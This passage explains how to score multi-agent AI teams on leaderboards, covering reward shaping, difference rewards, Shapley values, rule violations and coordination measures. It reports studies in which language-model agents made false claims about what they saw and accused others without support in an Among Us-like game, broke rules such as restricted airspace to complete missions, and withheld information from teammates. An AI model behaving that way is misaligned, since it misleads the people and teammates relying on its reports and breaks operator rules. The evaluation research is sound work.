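Teams that begin in the same state all lose the same amount, so their totals rank them in the same order as their outcomes. If teams attempt different missions, their starting potentials may differ, and the organisers have to add them back. With *γ* below 1, the potentials still cancel, but a late delivery counts for less than an early one.

Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses leave the best strategy unchanged, and that any other kind may change it unless the designer knows more about the task.

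Suppose the direct route to the clinic has three waypoints, and the potential is 2 points for each waypoint the team has passed. A team that reaches the third waypoint, returns to the second, reaches the third again and gives up collects 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 6 points, then loses 6 when the mission ends, for a total of 0. A team that delivers collects 6, loses 6 and receives 20 for the delivery. If the organisers instead awarded 2 points for each waypoint visit, the team that gave up would keep 10.

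This cancellation also limits shaping's usefulness for a leaderboard. A team that fails at the last waypoint and a team that never leaves the depot both total 0, so shaping adds no partial credit to the final ranking. It still helps in training because feedback arrives earlier.

If the organisers leave the final potential in the total to separate those teams, the score becomes ordinary partial credit, which can outweigh success. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the first totals 110 and the second totals 1,000, so the end state with no reward ranks higher.

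In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several agents. Each agent's best strategy then depends on what the others do, so Devlin and Kudenko examined Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. They proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, though Grześ later showed that non-zero potentials in end states can add a new equilibrium.

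Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game in which the first agent either takes a safe option worth 9 points or moves the game to a state where both agents must choose. They earn 10 points if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't.

| Bonus during training | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The 10-point outcome in 72% of cases |
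| Potential that favours matching | The 10-point outcome in all cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe 9-point outcome |
| Fixed bonuses, including 30 points for a mismatch | To mismatch and lose 10 points |

The potential that favoured mismatching did some harm, but the agents still reached an equilibrium of the original game. The fixed bonuses rewarded failure, because the 30 points for mismatching outweighed the 10-point loss.

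### What each agent contributed

A team's success rate doesn't show which of its members were useful. A difference reward measures this by comparing the team's result with the result it would have had without the agent:

difference reward = team's result − team's result without the agent

Wolpert and Tumer called it the "Wonderful Life" reward in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). It has a property that *COSAC* (2026), a paper on credit within teams, defines as factoredness: if the teammates' actions stay fixed, anything an agent does to raise its own reward also raises the team's. This holds because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did. Sending an extra message doesn't raise an agent's reward if the message has no effect on the team's.

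Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared difference rewards with an activity measure in a simulation where eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a grid. An agent's difference reward for a step is how much more would have burned without its firefighting. Moghaddasi could measure this because the simulator can replay any moment with the same random events. The activity measure counted the cells an agent treated at or next to the fire. If two agents treat the same cell in the same way, both get credit in the count, but each has a difference reward of zero.

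Training with difference rewards lowered the burn score to 20.9%, from 26.6% when all agents shared one team reward. The burn score is a measure of burning time averaged over the map. Difference rewards beat both the shared reward and the count in all eight sets of training runs. The agents were small neural networks in one simulator, so the size of the gain may not carry over to language models.

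Difference rewards can mislead when agents duplicate each other. Suppose a driver works with two planners, either of whom can plan the whole route.

| Agents present | Missions delivered |
|---|---|
| Driver and both planners | 80% |
| Driver and one planner | 80% |
| Driver alone | 20% |
| No driver | 0% |

The driver's difference reward is 80 − 0 = 80 points, and each planner's is 80 − 80 = 0. An operator who removed both planners because of those zeros would cut the success rate from 80% to 20%.

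The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, handles duplication better. It is the average amount an agent adds when it joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Driver adds | Planner 1 adds | Planner 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, planner 1, planner 2 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Driver, planner 2, planner 1 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
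| Planner 1, driver, planner 2 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner 1, planner 2, driver | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner 2, driver, planner 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner 2, planner 1, driver | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 60 | 10 | 10 |

The three values add up to the team's 80%, as Shapley values always do when an empty team achieves nothing. Difference rewards may not add up to the team's score. If all three agents were essential, each would get the full 80 points, for a total of 240.

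An operator deciding whether to drop one agent needs the difference reward, but the Shapley value is better for dividing credit among the whole team. The Shapley value takes more work to compute because the evaluator needs a result for every possible subset of the team. Three agents form 8 subsets, counting the empty one, and ten agents form 1,024. Li and colleagues avoided Shapley values in their training method for this reason. An evaluator can reduce the work by randomly sampling the orders in which agents join the team.

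### Why removing an agent changes the others

Both measures depend on what the remaining agents do when one is missing. Suppose two planners normally plan half the route each. If the evaluator replays a successful run without planner 1's messages, the driver has only half a route and may never arrive, so planner 1 looks essential. If the evaluator reruns the mission without planner 1, planner 2 plans the whole route, so planner 1 looks useless. The replay measures what planner 1 contributed to that run, while the rerun measures how easily the team can replace planner 1.

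Moghaddasi used both methods. To train agents, the simulator replayed a single step with everyone else's actions fixed. It replayed the rest of the episode to measure an action's full effect, letting the teammates react to what they saw. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so an evaluator would have to rerun each mission many times to separate an agent's effect from chance.

The evaluator also has to decide what takes the missing agent's place. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) substitutes a default action and notes that choosing one can be difficult. In the pairs that Li and colleagues trained, the Solver can answer without the Thinker, and in some pairs it did better alone, but removing the Solver leaves no answer to score. An evaluator could use a weak model as a stand-in, but would then have to report which model it was, because an agent's measured contribution depends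 on what replaces it.

Rewarding the Thinker for its measured contribution helped somewhat. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, all four models in the main comparison scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model scored 45.0%, compared with 57.5% with the shared reward. The new method also used more computation, so the comparison favours it slightly.

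Estimating contributions with a trained model takes less computation than rerunning missions, but the estimates can be badly wrong. Moghaddasi trained four neural networks that predicted the team's overall result well (*R*² of about 0.9). But their estimates of how much individual actions contributed were 9 to 42 times larger than the contributions measured by replay. Leaderboard operators who publish estimated contributions should therefore check some of them by removing agents and rerunning the missions.

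### The case against success alone

Easier missions can separate teams that would otherwise all fail. But a success rate also leaves out other things that operators may care about.

One capable agent may also do all the work. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a cooking game with 30 tasks, the agents have to cooperate because they work in separate areas and have different abilities. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds kitchens in which either of two agents can finish the task alone, so a completed dish doesn't show that they cooperated. Across three model families, high success rates often occurred alongside redundant actions, requests that the partner answered late or never, and moves that a checking program had to correct. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role.

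These are good reasons to measure coordination, but not necessarily to reward it in the ranking. If redundant actions cost the operator money, they already appear in the cost column. If an agent works well with only one kind of partner, the evaluator can test it with several kinds and rank it by its success with all of them. That takes more runs, so an evaluator who can't do that many might use unanswered requests as a warning sign, after checking that they predict failure with new partners.

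A team can also complete missions by breaking rules. Suppose team D flies through restricted airspace in a fifth of its successful deliveries. If the operator would reject those deliveries, they should count as failures, which lowers D's success rate from 75% to 60%. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the rule changes the score. Serious violations should also be reported separately, because a single rate is a poor guide to rare events. A team with no violations in 200 missions could still have a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%.

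In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious problem in a game similar to *Among Us*. Five crew members carry out tasks in a ten-room building while a hidden impostor tries to eliminate them. The crew can win by finishing its tasks or by voting out the impostor. A language model extracted the factual claims from the players' discussions, and a program checked them against the game's log. A person reviewed 200 of these claims and found that both the extraction and the program's verdict were correct for 199.

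| Crew's model | Games won | False claims about locations and sightings | Accusations without any support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 had the strongest crew, but about one in six of its checkable claims about where players had been or whom it had seen was false. Claude made the fewest false claims but was worse than GPT-5.5 at acting on the impostor's lies. After meetings in which the impostor told a provable lie, Claude's crews voted the impostor out 58.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.5's crews.

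Each model played 90 games as the crew, so the gap in wins between GPT-5.5 and Claude could be due to chance. Across the nine pairings of crew and impostor, the crew's win rate and its rate of false claims have a rank correlation of 0.24, calculated from the published results. Nine pairings are too few for a precise estimate, but crews with more false claims did not tend to lose more often in these results.

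Yuan and colleagues report outcomes, behaviour and statements separately. Combining them into one score would make the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice. An equal average of the win rate and the share of location claims that were not false puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude by 0.9 points. Adding the share of accusations with some support, with equal weight, puts Claude ahead by 0.2 points. A buyer who only wants the impostor found has no reason to accept either average, but one who wants agents to patrol a building and report what they saw should make accurate reports part of the mission.

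### Which measures deserve a column

A process measure deserves its own column if it helps readers fix a team, predict how it will do elsewhere or work out what it will cost. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) shows how useful such columns can be. The researchers ran teams of ten identical agents, who needed information from one another to complete their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and their instructions were to maximise the team's revenue. The researchers then automated either the requests for information or the replies. The table shows four of the eight models, all from 2025, and gives completed tasks as a percentage of the number completed by a simple program that always asked and always shared.

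| Model | Tasks completed | Messages per task | Tasks completed with automatic requests | Tasks completed with automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 3.1 | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 3.5 | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 5.0 | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 29.0 | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Simple program | 100% | 7.7 | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did poorly, but for opposite reasons. Automatic replies raised o3 to 94.9%, so it could do the tasks, but its agents didn't reliably share information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but was bad at requesting information and submitting finished tasks. A small payment for truthful sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that carried out the work badly.

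The message count alone would not have revealed this, and neither a higher nor a lower count is reliably better. The program needed 7.7 messages per task, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and far fewer than o3. Rewarding messages would therefore favour o3, while penalising them would rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above perfect play.

A process measure should count toward a total score only if the operator can say how much of it would make up for a failed mission. An operator may be able to say this for money or time, but hardly for messages, checkpoints or ratings of teamwork. These last three should be left out of every total, especially when agents can raise them without helping the mission.

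| Measure | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| Completed missions | The ranking |
| Violations that would make the operator reject the result | The definition of success, with the uncorrected rate beside it |
| Cost and time | Their own columns, and as tiebreakers between near-equals |
| Progress in failed missions | Its own column, and as a tiebreaker between teams that almost never succeed |
| One agent's contribution | Its own column, with the name of the stand-in |
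| False claims and unanswered requests | Their own columns, unless accurate reports are part of the mission |
| Numbers of messages and actions | Their own columns, and no total |

### What a leaderboard should publish

Readers can check a ranking only if they can recalculate it, so the most useful thing to publish is the run-by-run table that evaluators need to test a score. The table should give the cost and each process measure in its own units, and include ungraded runs, marked as such. A buyer could use it to apply a different margin for counting results as nearly equal, remove missions unlike their own, or calculate the effective weight of each part of a composite score.

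Readers also need to know what the leaderboard tested. The Open Agent Leaderboard reports quality and cost for the complete agent, including its model, tools and planning strategy. A multi-agent leaderboard should also list the teammates and opponents in each run, and the number of private variants each developer tried before publishing a score.

The rule for success should be specific enough for someone else to apply. Organisers should publish it along with the verifier's version, the verifier's error rates on a human-labeled sample and the scores of a few probe agents.

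Finally, readers need the logs to find out why a team succeeded or failed. Yuan and colleagues released theirs, and Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* asks people who submit to the Gaia2 agent benchmark to upload all their results and traces. Published logs reveal the missions, so developers can then tune their agents to them. Organisers can limit this by keeping some missions secret, publishing only their outcomes, and releasing the logs once new missions replace them.
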